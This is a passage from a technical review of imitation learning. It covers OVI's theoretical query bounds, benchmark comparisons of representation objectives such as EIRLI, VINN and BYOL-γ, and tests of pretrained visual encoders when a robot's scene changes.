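In the corridor example, the expert never answers "stairwell", so the search in step 4 finds the function that assigns 1 to both corridors and 0 to the stairwell. With η = 1, one update lowers the stairwell's probability from 33% to 16%, and five updates lower it to 0.3%. The final average is somewhat higher because it includes the early rounds. Left and right remain equally likely, so the robot picks a corridor at random and ignores the screen.

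To come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, OVI needs on the order of

H⁵R⁴ · log|A| · log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴

expert queries, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, where |A| is the number of actions. Neither the number of states nor the complexity of the expert's policy appears in this bound. The cost is a steep dependence on the other quantities. For a task with ten steps, three actions, R at 1, log(|F|/δ) at 5 and ε at 0.1, the expression gives about 5.5 billion queries. A variant called OVI+ needs on the order of H³R² · log(|F|/δ)/ε² queries, or 500,000 in this example, but its number of trial runs still grows as 1/ε⁴. Viano and colleagues leave open whether value-based imitation must depend this strongly on H.

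Viano and colleagues prove that a learner may still need a number of interactions proportional to the number of states under the weaker assumption that it can represent only the reward function. The reward indicates which states are good but not which actions lead to them. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if a learner is restricted to a policy class that excludes the expert's policy, even direct access to the expert's values does not improve the statistical guarantee. This is compatible with OVI's guarantee, which depends on a small class containing the value function.

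### Why recordings are not enough

OVI needs an expert it can query, and Viano and colleagues prove that value realizability alone does not let an offline learner succeed with few demonstrations. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns tasks with two steps and about X states, where F contains only two candidate value functions. For any offline algorithm, at least one of these tasks requires on the order of X/ε demonstrations. With 10,000 states and ε at 0.1, that is about 100,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. OVI can solve these tasks with one query in a state that the expert never visits.

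In Theorem 4.2, Viano and colleagues consider offline algorithms that compute action probabilities from values, so that equally valued actions get equal probabilities. They construct two three-state tasks and show that every such algorithm has an expected loss of at least ¼ on one of them, even with unlimited demonstrations.

A change to the corridor example shows why. Suppose the expert always goes left, and the right corridor ends at two doors, one to the ward and one to the stairwell. The expert would pick the correct door, so both corridors have the same value, but no recording shows the doors. The two functions in F differ only in which door they rate as safe. The learner goes right on half its runs and reaches the doors without knowing which is safe. Either door could be the safe one, so in one of the two possible hospitals the robot falls at least half the time it reaches the doors,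 or on at least a quarter of all runs. OVI would reach the doors during training and ask the expert. BC would also succeed, because "always go left" is easy to represent and keeps the robot away from the doors.

Stronger assumptions can make offline value-based imitation possible. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) introduced SPOIL, an offline algorithm that requires the learner to be able to represent the value function of every policy, including those SPOIL produces during training, but does not require a realizable expert policy. Viano and colleagues show that SPOIL also works with value realizability alone if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the states well enough, but they do not consider such coverage easy to achieve in practice.

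### Shrinking the learner's network

Viano and colleagues compared OVI with BC, DAgger and SPOIL on four simulated control tasks. The expert's and learners' networks all had two hidden layers, with 64 units per layer for the expert and between 2 and 64 for the learners. BC and SPOIL received 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI received 10 rounds of expert answers on their own trajectories. The researchers averaged results over 50 random seeds and scaled returns so that the expert scored 1 and a very poor policy scored 0.

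| Task | Expert's return (score 1) | Poor policy's return (score 0) | Stronger methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 8 | Value-based (OVI, SPOIL) |
| Acrobot | −77.1 | −500 | Value-based (OVI, SPOIL) |
| LunarLander | 270 | −600 | Interactive (OVI, DAgger) |
| Pendulum | −176.6 | −1,650 | Interactive (OVI, DAgger) |

With 64 units per layer, BC and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. Their scores fell as the learner's network shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL generally got worse faster than OVI, which fits SPOIL's stronger requirement on what the network can represent.

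The results agree with the theory, but network width is only a proxy for realizability. The experiment did not establish which policies or value functions a two-unit network can represent. Unlike the version of OVI in the theorem, the tested version uses one network for all time steps and trains on states from both the expert's and the learner's runs. The researchers tuned every method with the full-sized network and kept those settings for the smaller ones, so retuning might change the gaps. The observations in these tasks are short lists of numbers, so it is unclear whether the same advantage would appear with a small image encoder.

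### What a learner can lose while matching return

Viano and colleagues also measured how closely OVI and DAgger matched the expert's behaviour on a synthetic task with a huge number of optimal policies, one of which the expert follows. OVI approached the expert's return much faster than DAgger. They then compared the distributions of whole trajectories using total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. This distance to the expert fell as DAgger trained but stayed constant for OVI, so OVI approached the expert's return without its states and actions becoming more like the expert's.

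Language models can show a similar split. Viano and colleagues cite *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) for the finding that a student model trained with a teacher's feedback on the student's own outputs can rival the teacher's accuracy while assigning very different probabilities to possible next words.

A difference of this kind is harmless if the return measures everything that matters. But suppose the tiles on the hospital screen encode where the cleaners are working, and the expert's table sends the robot down the corridor they are not in. If the reward counts only deliveries, both corridors have the same value, so a robot trained by OVI with the simple value class would drive through the cleaners' corridor on half its runs and still match the expert's return. This is an inference from OVI's objective, and Viano and colleagues do not report testing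 such a case.

BC would reproduce the expert's habit if it could represent the table and had enough demonstrations. Because BC never uses the reward, Foster and colleagues' bound applies to any quantity that totals at most R over a run, including the number of times the robot disturbs a cleaner. That guarantee doesn't hold for a network too small to represent the table, and such a network trained with BC may also make mistakes that reduce the number of deliveries.

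OVI does not observe rewards either, so what it preserves depends on the class F that the engineer chooses. Its guarantee holds for every reward whose value function under the expert belongs to F. The engineer could extend the guarantee to the cleaners by adding value functions that penalise disturbing them. But those functions would have to depend on the tiles, so the learner would again need to represent the table.

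## Benchmark comparisons of representation objectives

Whether representation objectives help in practice depends on how closely real encoders meet the conditions in these theorems, which only experiments can establish. In a comparison called EIRLI, Chen and colleagues added five objectives to BC and GAIL on ten tasks with image observations. On average, the objectives improved on BC with unaltered images, but so did image augmentation alone. Two other studies, one of a door-opening robot and one mostly of simulated mazes, found larger gains.

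### Ten tasks and five objectives

Three of the EIRLI tasks use simulated bodies from DeepMind Control: a running cheetah, a reaching arm and a spinning finger. A trained reinforcement-learning agent served as the expert and supplied 250 recordings per task. These tasks barely test generalisation, because the learner sees the same kind of scene in testing as in training.

Four tasks come from Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels. Two levels of one game can look very different even though the same strategy works in both. Chen and colleagues trained the learners by behavioural cloning on about 110,000 frames of expert play from 100 levels, then tested them on those levels and on 100 new ones.

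The last three tasks come from the MAGICAL benchmark. The learner gets five human demonstrations of one version of a task, and for EIRLI the encoder also gets 150,000 steps of random behaviour in that version. The tests then change the colours, shapes, layout, number of objects or dynamics, or several of these at once. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), learners trained on a single task failed to cope with such changes. Augmentation helped only slightly, and training on several tasks sometimes made the results worse.

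Two of the five objectives are contrastive. SimCLR pairs two altered copies of one image, and temporal CPC pairs a frame with the frame eight steps later. The other three are reconstruction (using a variational autoencoder, or VAE), forward dynamics and inverse dynamics.

Chen and colleagues used each objective to pretrain the encoder before BC, to train it jointly with BC, and to pretrain GAIL's policy and discriminator. They ran every combination with at least five random seeds. The BC runs with an objective also used augmented images, so the fair baseline is BC with augmentation but no representation objective.

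### Augmentation and pretraining

The last two columns of the table give the range from the worst objective to the best. The expert's scores for the two Procgen games come from the training levels.

| Task | Expert | BC, unaltered images | BC, augmented images | BC with pretraining | BC with joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 827 | 617 | 690 | 458 to 687 | 716 to 724 |
| Reacher | 977 | 452 | 874 | 774 to 907 | 889 to 912 |
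| Finger | 963 | 940 | 730 | 718 to 751 | 725 to 755 |
| CoinRun, new levels | 8.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 to 7.0 | 6.0 to 6.9 |
| Fruitbot, new levels | 29.75 | 2.2 | 13.7 | −3 to 15.6 | 3.3 to 10.9 |
| MoveToRegion | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.35 to 0.77 |
| MoveToCorner | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.02 to 0.82 |
| MatchRegions | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.44 |

Augmentation usually changed the score more than pretraining did. On Reacher, augmentation raised the score by 422 points, and the best pretrained encoder added another 33. On new Fruitbot levels, augmentation raised the score from 2.2 to 13.7, and the best pretrained encoder raised it to 15.6. On the finger task, augmentation lowered the score by 210 points, and no pretrained encoder recovered more than 21 of them.

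Chen and colleagues marked each score that beat augmented BC at the 5% level in a one-sided test, without correcting for the number of comparisons. The results for BC with pretraining include 70 comparisons, from five objectives on 14 scores. Each Procgen game has two scores, one for old levels and one for new. If the objectives made no difference, chance would produce about three or four marks. There are nine marks, five of them on MoveToRegion. The other four, out of 65 comparisons, are about what chance would produce.

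A one-sided test for gains does not flag losses, and some losses were large. Pretraining on forward dynamics lowered the cheetah score from 690 to 482 and the score on new Fruitbot levels from 13.7 to −3, even though pretraining lasted only 5,000 batches and the BC that followed lasted a million. Some effects of pretraining therefore survived fine-tuning, so the small gains elsewhere cannot be explained simply by fine-tuning erasing those effects.

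### Colour and layout

Image augmentation lowered BC's score on MoveToRegion. All five pretrained encoders beat augmented BC, but they only roughly matched BC without augmentation. The results for individual versions of the task are more informative than the average.

| Version of MoveToRegion | BC, unaltered images | BC, augmented images | BC with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
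| New colours | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| New layout | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| All changes together | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.42 to 0.50 |

Pretraining made the policy almost insensitive to colour but worse at coping with a new layout. For a robot arm that puts mugs on a shelf, this would help if the household bought mugs in new colours but hurt if it moved the shelf. An engineer who saw only the average would not know about this trade-off.

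It is unclear why colour mattered less after pretraining. Chen and colleagues altered image colours when pretraining the two contrastive encoders but not the other three, which gained about as much.

On MatchRegions, pretraining gave a similar gain with new colours, but the policies handled layout changes much worse. With new colours, pretraining raised the score from 0.53 to between 0.66 and 0.71. Augmented BC scored 0.76 on the demonstrated version, but 0.05 both after a change of layout and with extra objects. Every pretrained encoder scored between 0.04 and 0.06 on those two versions. The objectives made the policy less dependent on appearance but did not enable it to handle a different arrangement.

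### Joint training and GAIL

Joint training looks better on DeepMind Control. The objective had a higher average than augmented BC in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and Chen and colleagues marked 11 of these as significant. The gains were small, at most 34 points on the cheetah task and 38 on Reacher.

Batch size may explain some of this. Chen and colleagues list batches of 64 for joint training and 32 for BC after pretraining, yet the augmented BC scores on DeepMind Control are identical in both sets of results. If they used the same BC runs for both comparisons, the jointly trained policies had batches twice as large as their baseline's.

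On the other benchmarks, joint training scored significantly higher in only two of 55 comparisons. On new Fruitbot levels, all five objectives lowered the score. On MAGICAL, two objectives nearly stopped the policy from learning. With temporal CPC, the policy averaged 0.01 on MatchRegions and 0.02 on MoveToCorner, and with inverse dynamics it averaged 0.23 and 0.30.

Temporal CPC scored 0.03 on the demonstrated version of MoveToCorner, compared with 0.95 for augmented BC, so these collapses were not failures to generalise. The same objective did no harm when used for pretraining, averaging 0.80 on that task. Chen and colleagues do not discuss the cause, but the second loss may have dominated the shared encoder when there were only five demonstrations to learn from. They warn that a study using DeepMind Control alone might have concluded that representation learning usually helps BC.

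GAIL gained little from pretraining and far more from augmenting the discriminator's images. On the finger task, it scored 868 with augmentation and 0 without. Pretraining on forward or inverse dynamics did raise its score on new CoinRun levels from 3.4 to about 6, but BC with unaltered images scored 6.5. On Fruitbot, GAIL scored below zero with every encoder, and comparing encoders reveals little about representations when the method using them has not learned the task.

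### Why the objectives may have helped so little

Similar objectives work well in image classification, which uses the same kinds of networks and losses as BC. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the explanation in the data and offer several hypotheses.

The first proposed explanation is that expert actions depend on small local details. In MAGICAL, turning the robot by a few degrees can change the correct action from "left" to "right" while the image hardly changes. In image classification, by contrast, a photograph of a plane differs from one of a deer in almost every respect, so an encoder that captures only the most obvious differences is still useful.

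They illustrate this with sample images grouped by label for a classification dataset and by expert action for MAGICAL and Procgen. The contrast is easy to see, but they did not measure it. They also left out DeepMind Control, whose continuous actions don't sort into discrete groups. Joint training helped consistently only on that benchmark, and the images can't show whether its actions depend less on fine detail.

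The second hypothesis is that the encoders keep information about how well the game is going rather than which action to take. Chen and colleagues ran seven CoinRun demonstrations through a VAE encoder and plotted the representations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close. Points with similar expected returns formed clusters, but points with the same action did not. Being near the coin at the end of a level affects much of the screen, so an encoder trained to reconstruct the screen could easily capture it.

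The plot covers one encoder and one game. Frames close together in a recording usually look alike and have similar expected returns, so the clusters might partly reflect closeness in time. Chen and colleagues compare the plot with a classification plot from a different network, trained with a different objective on a large image collection. Training a simple action predictor on the frozen representation would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

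If the hypothesis is right, imitation methods that learn rewards or values should benefit more from these encoders than BC does. Chen and colleagues cite work by Yang and Nachum in which pretraining helped a value-learning method but not BC, though the inputs were state readings rather than images. In their own GAIL experiments, pretraining the discriminator hardly helped, which points the other way because a discriminator resembles a reward function. They note that a GAIL discriminator doesn't generally converge to a valid reward, so this is not a direct test either.

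The third hypothesis is that SimCLR's encoder represents the background at the expense of details that the policy needs. The encoder responded mainly to the background in CoinRun, and mainly to the moving objects in the finger task, where the background hardly changes. If this mattered for imitation, SimCLR should have lowered the score in CoinRun and raised it in the finger task. But pretraining with SimCLR barely changed the scores, which were 6.8 on new CoinRun levels, compared with 6.7 for augmented BC, and 726 on the finger task, compared with 730. The pixel maps behind this hypothesis show what the encoder responded to after SimCLR training, which later training with BC may have changed.

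Chen and colleagues also tried to rule out poor design choices in SimCLR. They changed the small network between the encoder and the loss, added a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and added a penalty for keeping unnecessary information. None of these changes made a significant difference on MAGICAL.

### Choosing actions from similar frames

EIRLI trained a neural action head on every encoder, so good results could come from the representation or from training the head. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, removed the trained head. Their method, VINN (visual imitation through nearest neighbours), looks up the recorded frames whose representations are closest to the current one and averages their actions.

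The encoder starts from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It then trains on the demonstration frames, without their actions, using BYOL (bootstrap your own latent). In this self-predictive objective, the network predicts the representation of one altered copy of an image from another altered copy. After this training, the encoder stays fixed.

If e is the current representation, and e_i and a_i are the representation and action of the i-th nearest recorded frame, the chosen action is

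â = Σ_i exp(−‖e − e_i‖) · a_i / Σ_i exp(−‖e − e_i‖)

Suppose two neighbours are at distances of 0.5 and 1.5, which gives them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the person moved the gripper 2 cm forward in the nearer frame and 1 cm forward in the farther one, the robot moves it about 1.73 cm forward.

The method assumes that similar images call for similar actions, and that an average of good actions is also good. Both assumptions can fail. If half the demonstrators carried a mug around the left side of a kettle and half around the right, the average action would steer the mug into the kettle.

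Pari and colleagues tested VINN on a mobile robot opening kitchen cabinets. Three people recorded the 71 training demonstrations with a camera on a hand-held grabber. The robot made ten attempts on each of three cabinets from the demonstrations, starting from slightly different positions. VINN opened the door in 80% of the 30 attempts, compared with 53.3% for BC on the same frozen encoder. BC that trained the whole network from ImageNet weights never grasped the handle, even with augmented images.

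To isolate the effect of the objective, Pari and colleagues also tested nearest neighbours with the ImageNet encoder and no BYOL training. This version opened no doors in 30 attempts. It used the same action rule as VINN, so the difference in results came from the extra training on kitchen frames. This is much stronger evidence for an objective than anything in EIRLI, though it comes from a single robot task.

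This difference barely showed in how accurately the methods predicted recorded actions. On held-out door recordings, the mean squared error was 0.092 for VINN and 0.098 for the ImageNet version. BC on the BYOL encoder had a higher error, 0.119, yet it opened more than half the doors. Pari and colleagues still consider a low error necessary for good performance on the robot. On a pushing task, VINN's error was 0.243, higher than the 0.212 of a baseline that ignored the camera and repeated the average recorded action for each moment.

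They then covered parts of one cabinet and gave each policy ten attempts per condition.

| Cabinet | BC on the BYOL encoder | VINN |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 80% |
| Signs and handle covered | 10% | 70% |
| One bin covered as well | 0% | 50% |
| Both bins covered as well | 0% | 0% |

Across the three changed conditions, VINN succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and BC in one. Pari and colleagues describe these conditions as novel scenes, but the robot had seen this cabinet in training, so the test doesn't show how VINN would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen. Both policies used a BYOL encoder, so the gap comes from how they chose actions. Pari and colleagues suggest that after a small deviation, VINN's averaged actions tend to bring the gripper back towards the recorded path. With every landmark hidden, VINN still produced actions but never opened the door.

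### Recombining recorded journeys

The door-opening policy had demonstrations of the whole task. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, by Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, examines whether a representation can help a policy combine parts of different recordings.

Suppose one recording shows the hospital robot going from the pharmacy to the lift, and another shows it going from the lift to the ward. Goal-conditioned BC trains a policy to choose actions from the current state and a goal, and takes the goal from later in the same recording. The policy is therefore never trained to start from the pharmacy with the ward as its goal, even though the two recordings together cover that route.

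The idea is to give the lift and the ward similar representations, because the robot tends to reach the ward after the lift. A policy that can get from the pharmacy to the lift may then head for the lift first when the ward is its new goal.

A successor representation records this kind of relation. For a state s and a possible later state s′, it adds up the probabilities of being in s′ after each number of steps, with less weight on later steps:

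M(s, s′) = P(next state is s′) + γ · P(s′ after two steps) + γ² · P(s′ after three steps) + …

Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values for each starting state add up to 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the robot takes one step from the pharmacy to the lift and another to the ward, where it stays. Starting from the pharmacy, the lift and the ward each get a value of 0.5. A representation of single steps would give the lift 1 and the ward 0, so it would not link the pharmacy to the ward.

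Lawson and colleagues build this longer view into a self-predictive objective called BYOL-γ. Ordinary one-step BYOL predicts the representation of the next state. BYOL-γ predicts the representation of a state k steps ahead, and draws k at random for each training example:

P(k) = (1 − γ)γ^(k−1)

loss = average of f(ψ(φ(s_t)), φ̄(s_{t+k}))

φ is the encoder, ψ is the predictor and f measures the difference between two representations. The bar marks a target that passes no gradient back to the encoder. The target is 100 steps ahead on average when γ is 0.99, and is always the next state when γ is 0. The full version also gives the predictor the current action and trains a second predictor that predicts backwards in time. The policy trains on the BC loss plus this loss weighted by α.

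The theorem shows that the objective approximates a compressed form of the successor representation under strict conditions. The number of states must be finite, the encoder and predictor must be linear, the encoder must start with perpendicular components, and every state must be equally likely in the data. Movement must also be symmetric, so that going from one state to another is as likely as going back. A robot that can fall off a ledge but can't climb back violates the symmetry condition.

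Recordings from several demonstrators create a further gap between the argument for recombination and what BYOL-γ learns. The argument requires the successor representation of the demonstrators' combined behaviour, which links the pharmacy to the ward through the lift. BYOL-γ takes both states in each training pair from one recording, so it learns a mixture of the demonstrators' separate successor representations. Any link between the pharmacy and the ward can arise only indirectly, through the encoder that both recordings train on the lift. A contrastive objective has the additional problem of pushing apart states from different recordings.

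### Results in the mazes

Lawson and colleagues tested these objectives on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which the policy has to reach a given goal. In most tasks, an ant-like or humanoid robot has to cross a maze. The training recordings span at most four maze cells, but the tests include longer journeys. The researchers used ten seeds for the five tasks that give the policy state readings and four seeds for the three that give it images. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

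| Method | Five tasks with state readings | Three tasks with images | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned BC | 21 | 34 | 26 |
| With one-step BYOL | 23 | 32 | 26 |
| With a contrastive objective over time | 26 | 28 | 27 |
| With TD-SR | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| With BYOL-γ | 33 | 37 | 35 |

TD-SR estimates the successor representation of each state from its estimate for the next state, which lets it connect separate recordings. It does about as well as BYOL-γ on state readings but worse on images.

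BYOL-γ helped much more on some tasks than on others. It raised success from 29% to 51% for the humanoid in a medium maze and from 3% to 19% for the ant in a large one, but only from 24% to 25% when the ant played football. When Lawson and colleagues set γ to 0 but kept the other additions, average success on seven tasks fell from 33% to 24%. Removing the action input or the backward predictor left the average at 33%. These results suggest that predicting further ahead produced most of the benefit.

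They also compared distances between representations with the lengths of the shortest paths through the mazes. The more closely a method's distances matched the path lengths, the higher its average success. EIRLI's plots show no such link between a property of the representation and the policy's score.

The comparison with plain BC somewhat favours BYOL-γ, because Lawson and colleagues tried four values of α for each task and reported the best, while plain BC has no such weight to tune. They ran a similar search for the other added objectives, so the comparison among the added objectives is fairer.

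A change in the network also affects the image results. Standard goal-conditioned BC feeds the current image and the goal image into one encoder, while the versions with BYOL-γ encode them separately. With separate encoding and no added objective, BC's success in the medium visual maze fell from 67% to 37%. Adding BYOL-γ raised it to 68%. The objective clearly helped, but it mostly made up for the loss caused by separate encoding.

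In the largest maze, every method failed to reach the most distant goals. On seven of the tasks, a hierarchical version of BYOL-γ, which first chooses an intermediate goal, averaged 45%, compared with 63% for HIQL, a hierarchical method that learns values from the recordings.

A policy can also succeed in these tests without copying an expert faithfully. No demonstrator made the recombined journey, and the demonstrators may have had a reason to avoid it. If hospital staff never send medicine in the lift because it stops between floors, a policy that joins the two recordings would reach the ward in a test by doing something the staff avoid. OGBench would count this as a success because it measures whether the robot reaches the goal.

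### The objective or the test

Both studies with larger gains used self-predictive objectives, which EIRLI left out. Self-prediction alone can't explain their results, because one-step BYOL did no better on average than plain BC on OGBench. In the door-opening study, SimCLR's error on recorded actions was nearly the same as BYOL's (0.095 compared with 0.092). Pari and colleagues chose BYOL for the robot because it needed less tuning, so it is unclear whether SimCLR would also have opened the doors.

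The kind of generalisation a task requires also seems to matter. A contrastive objective over time, similar to one that gave no consistent gain in EIRLI, raised average success on OGBench's state-based tasks from 21% to 26%. BYOL-γ raised it to 33%. An encoder helps on these tasks if it captures which states lead to which, and BYOL-γ appears to do this better than the contrastive objective. Augmentation can train a policy to ignore the colour of a mug, but it can't teach the policy that the lift is on the way to the ward. The recordings contain that information, but plain BC makes little use of it.

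On the image tasks, the OGBench results look more like EIRLI's. The contrastive objective lowered the average from 34% to 28%, and BYOL-γ raised it by only three points. Lawson and colleagues found that all the objectives worked better on images when γ was 0.66, which means looking about three steps ahead on average, than when it was 0.99. The evidence for long-range prediction therefore comes mainly from the tasks with state readings.

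The two image studies also differ in how much BC could change the encoder. In EIRLI, BC could retrain the whole network, so it could learn useful features with or without a representation objective. VINN never trains its encoder on actions, so only BYOL could adapt the encoder from the general photographs it was pretrained on to kitchen cabinets. A representation objective can help more in that setting, whatever kind of generalisation the test requires.

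None of the three studies varied these factors separately. A future study could do so by running EIRLI's objectives on OGBench and BYOL-γ on MAGICAL, with the same augmentation and the same amount of tuning for plain BC. The MAGICAL versions with a new layout would be especially useful, because none of EIRLI's pretrained encoders improved on augmented BC there.

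## Tests of pretrained visual encoders when the scene changes

The encoders in EIRLI learned from recordings made in the same simulators as the tasks. Many robot engineers instead start from an encoder that someone else trained on millions of photographs or video frames. They hope that training on so many different rooms makes the encoder represent a mug in much the same way under any lamp and on any tablecloth. Testing this requires changing the scene after the policy is trained, which some of the best-known early studies did not do.

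### What the standard test isolates

In the standard test, researchers take an encoder pretrained on outside images and use BC to train an action head on it with demonstrations from one scene. They then run the policy, without further training, in that scene and in altered versions of it, which may have light from a different side, a new table texture, extra objects nearby, or a moved camera.

If the encoders stay frozen and every policy has the same head and demonstrations, any reliable difference in success comes from the encoder. Fine-tuning makes the comparison harder to interpret, because some encoders are easier to fine-tune than others. Even with frozen encoders, it can be hard to tell which property of the encoder caused a difference, because published encoders differ in their training images, objective, network design, size and image augmentation, often all at once.

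The meaning of a failure depends on what the researchers changed. New lighting doesn't alter where an expert would move the gripper, so a policy that fails under it is unfaithful in that it responds to features the expert ignores. The failure doesn't prove that the policy used the light as a cue, since new lighting may produce representations unlike any in the head's training data. Moving the mug also changes the correct action, so a policy may fail there even if its encoder locates the mug perfectly.

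### The dispute over frozen encoders

In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) compared frozen encoders with the true state, the simulator's own list of positions and other relevant quantities. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic homes, the policy had to reach a place shown in a picture. It learned from 10,000 recorded routes in each of five scenes. The other tasks covered locomotion, a robot hand and a kitchen arm in three simulated domains, with 25 to 100 demonstrations per task.

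Parisi and colleagues found that every pretrained encoder they tested outperformed a network trained from scratch. In Habitat, policies using MoCo, a contrastive encoder trained on ImageNet photographs, performed as well as policies given the true state. No encoder used as published did so in the other three domains. Combining features from several layers of one network matched or outperformed the true state in all four domains. Early layers were better for fine control and late layers for navigation.

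When MoCo was retrained with one kind of image augmentation at a time, cropping alone gave the best results on average, while colour changes alone did worse in three of the four domains. All these tests used the same kind of scene as the demonstrations, so they measured how much useful information the encoders kept, but not how stable that information was when the scene changed.

The network trained from scratch was a weak baseline because it learned from unaltered images. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the same simulated demonstrations and small network as Parisi and colleagues, but shifted the training images at random. On two tasks with a simulated hand, this raised average success from 19.4% to 63.1%. Parisi and colleagues' combined-layer encoder scored 52.9%. The gain fits EIRLI's finding that augmentation usually matters more than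 pretraining.

Hansen and colleagues compared behaviour-cloning policies on nine tasks, seven simulated and two physical. A network trained from scratch with shifted images beat the best of three frozen encoders on five of the nine tasks, even though the best encoder was chosen separately for each task. On the physical robot, the network trained from scratch picked up an object in 55% of attempts, compared with 35% for the best frozen encoder. It reached a target in 85% of attempts, compared with 90%. With 20 trials per task and two training seeds, neither gap is strong evidence that one approach is better. In simulation, frozen encoders did slightly better than the network trained from scratch when there were only ten demonstrations per task.

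Fine-tuning helped two of the three encoders, but only with augmentation. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, on the two hand tasks. The R3M and MVP encoders were trained mainly on videos of people handling objects.

| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned, unaltered images | Fine-tuned, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-layer MoCo | 52.9 | 50.5 | 65.0 |
| MVP | 44.0 | 18.7 | 31.1 |
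| R3M | 64.0 | 55.5 | 80.5 |

R3M and the MoCo encoder are convolutional networks, while MVP is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Hansen and colleagues suggest that MVP did badly because transformers are harder to optimise. If so, its low score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what its representation contained before fine-tuning.

They also tested policies in changed scenes, using four simulated control tasks and five seeds. With random colours for the robot, floor and background, the best frozen encoder had a normalised return of 37.2, while a network trained from scratch on images with randomly altered colours scored 53.1. When a moving video replaced the background, the frozen encoder scored 9.2 and the network trained from scratch scored 33.0. The latter score rose to 46.6 when the training images were blended with unrelated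 pictures instead of having their colours altered.

In each test, the augmentation that most resembled the change worked better. If engineers know that a kitchen will get new mugs, they can vary the mugs' colour in training, but this does not protect against changes nobody anticipated. Altering colours while training a head on a frozen encoder was ineffective, probably because the encoder could not adapt. The combined-layer MoCo encoder, whose original training included colour changes, was more robust than MVP and R3M, whose training did not include them.

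In *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control* (2023), Hu, Wang and colleagues showed that the ranking of encoders also depends on how the policy learns. They tested 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks with BC, reinforcement learning and a method whose reward grows as the encoder's representations of the learner's images approach those from an expert's run. R3M was the best encoder for BC and the second worst for the method with the encoder-based reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave unstable rankings, and repeating one set of runs with six new seeds changed R3M's success by about 25 percentage points.

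For BC, the best encoders kept the most information about the physical state. Hu and colleagues trained a linear layer to recover object locations and joint positions from each frozen representation. On five kitchen tasks, the layer's error had a correlation of −0.78 with BC's success, so encoders with lower error tended to produce better policies. EIRLI's plots lacked this kind of direct test. However, Hu and colleagues trained the layer in the environment where the policies acted, so a low error doesn't show that the layer would still locate the mug after someone changed the lamp.

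### Encoders built for manipulation

R3M's success with BC might suggest that video of people handling objects is the right data for pretraining a robot's visual encoder. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested whether that advantage holds when the scene changes. They froze 15 encoders and trained a small head on each, using ten demonstrations per task. The ten simulated tasks included opening a microwave, turning a knob and hammering a nail. Training with three seeds and two camera angles per task gave 60 policies for each encoder.

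The researchers then changed the lighting or surface textures, or added one, three or nine household objects to the scene. They ran 9,000 evaluations across these conditions. The policies also received readings from the robot's own sensors, so they needed the encoder mainly to find objects.

Four of the 15 encoders came from work on manipulation and control: R3M, two versions of MVP, and VIP, which learns from video without action labels. In unchanged scenes, R3M and VIP clearly outperformed standard encoders trained on ImageNet. In changed scenes, the best of the four ranked only seventh overall. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet with DINO, a self-supervised objective, did better than R3M, MVP and VIP on average, and under each type of change except extra objects in one of the two simulators.

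A high score in the original scene therefore did not reliably predict performance after the scene changed. The average success rate of the smaller version of MVP fell from 39.86% to 6.63%, a drop that testing only under the original lighting would not have revealed.

The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the ranking either. R3M and VIP were trained on about 4.3 million video frames, compared with 1.2 million images in ImageNet. DINOv2, a later encoder trained on 142 million images, did worse than the original DINO in both familiar and changed scenes.

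Burns and colleagues attribute part of the difference to augmentation. DINO and MoCo were trained on images with blur and altered colours, while the manipulation encoders were not. An encoder trained on photographs repainted in other textures also performed well. This agrees with the results of Hansen and colleagues. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, though, because a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs with only cropping and flipping also did better than R3M and MVP in changed scenes.

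Network design had some effect on robustness. Six of the seven encoders that did best in changed scenes were vision transformers. When a transformer and a convolutional network were trained with the same method, the transformer was much more robust in two of three pairs and about equally robust in the third. Fine-tuning did not restore the advantage of the manipulation encoders in the kitchen simulator, even with 25 demonstrations instead of 10.

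### Separating objects from the background

Burns and colleagues looked for a property that would predict robustness without training any robot policies. Among vision transformers, the best predictor was how closely the network's attention followed the outlines of objects. A vision transformer collects information from image patches into a summary vector, and attention weights determine how much each patch contributes. In some networks, these weights are concentrated on objects, although nobody trained the networks to outline them.

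To measure this, the researchers averaged the attention maps in the last block of the network, enlarged the result to the size of the image and turned it into a mask. They compared the mask with hand-labelled objects in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, using the Jaccard index:

J = (pixels in both the mask and the object) / (pixels in either)

Suppose a mug covers 400 pixels, the attention mask covers 300, and 200 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 500 pixels, so J is 200/500, or 0.4. J ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match.

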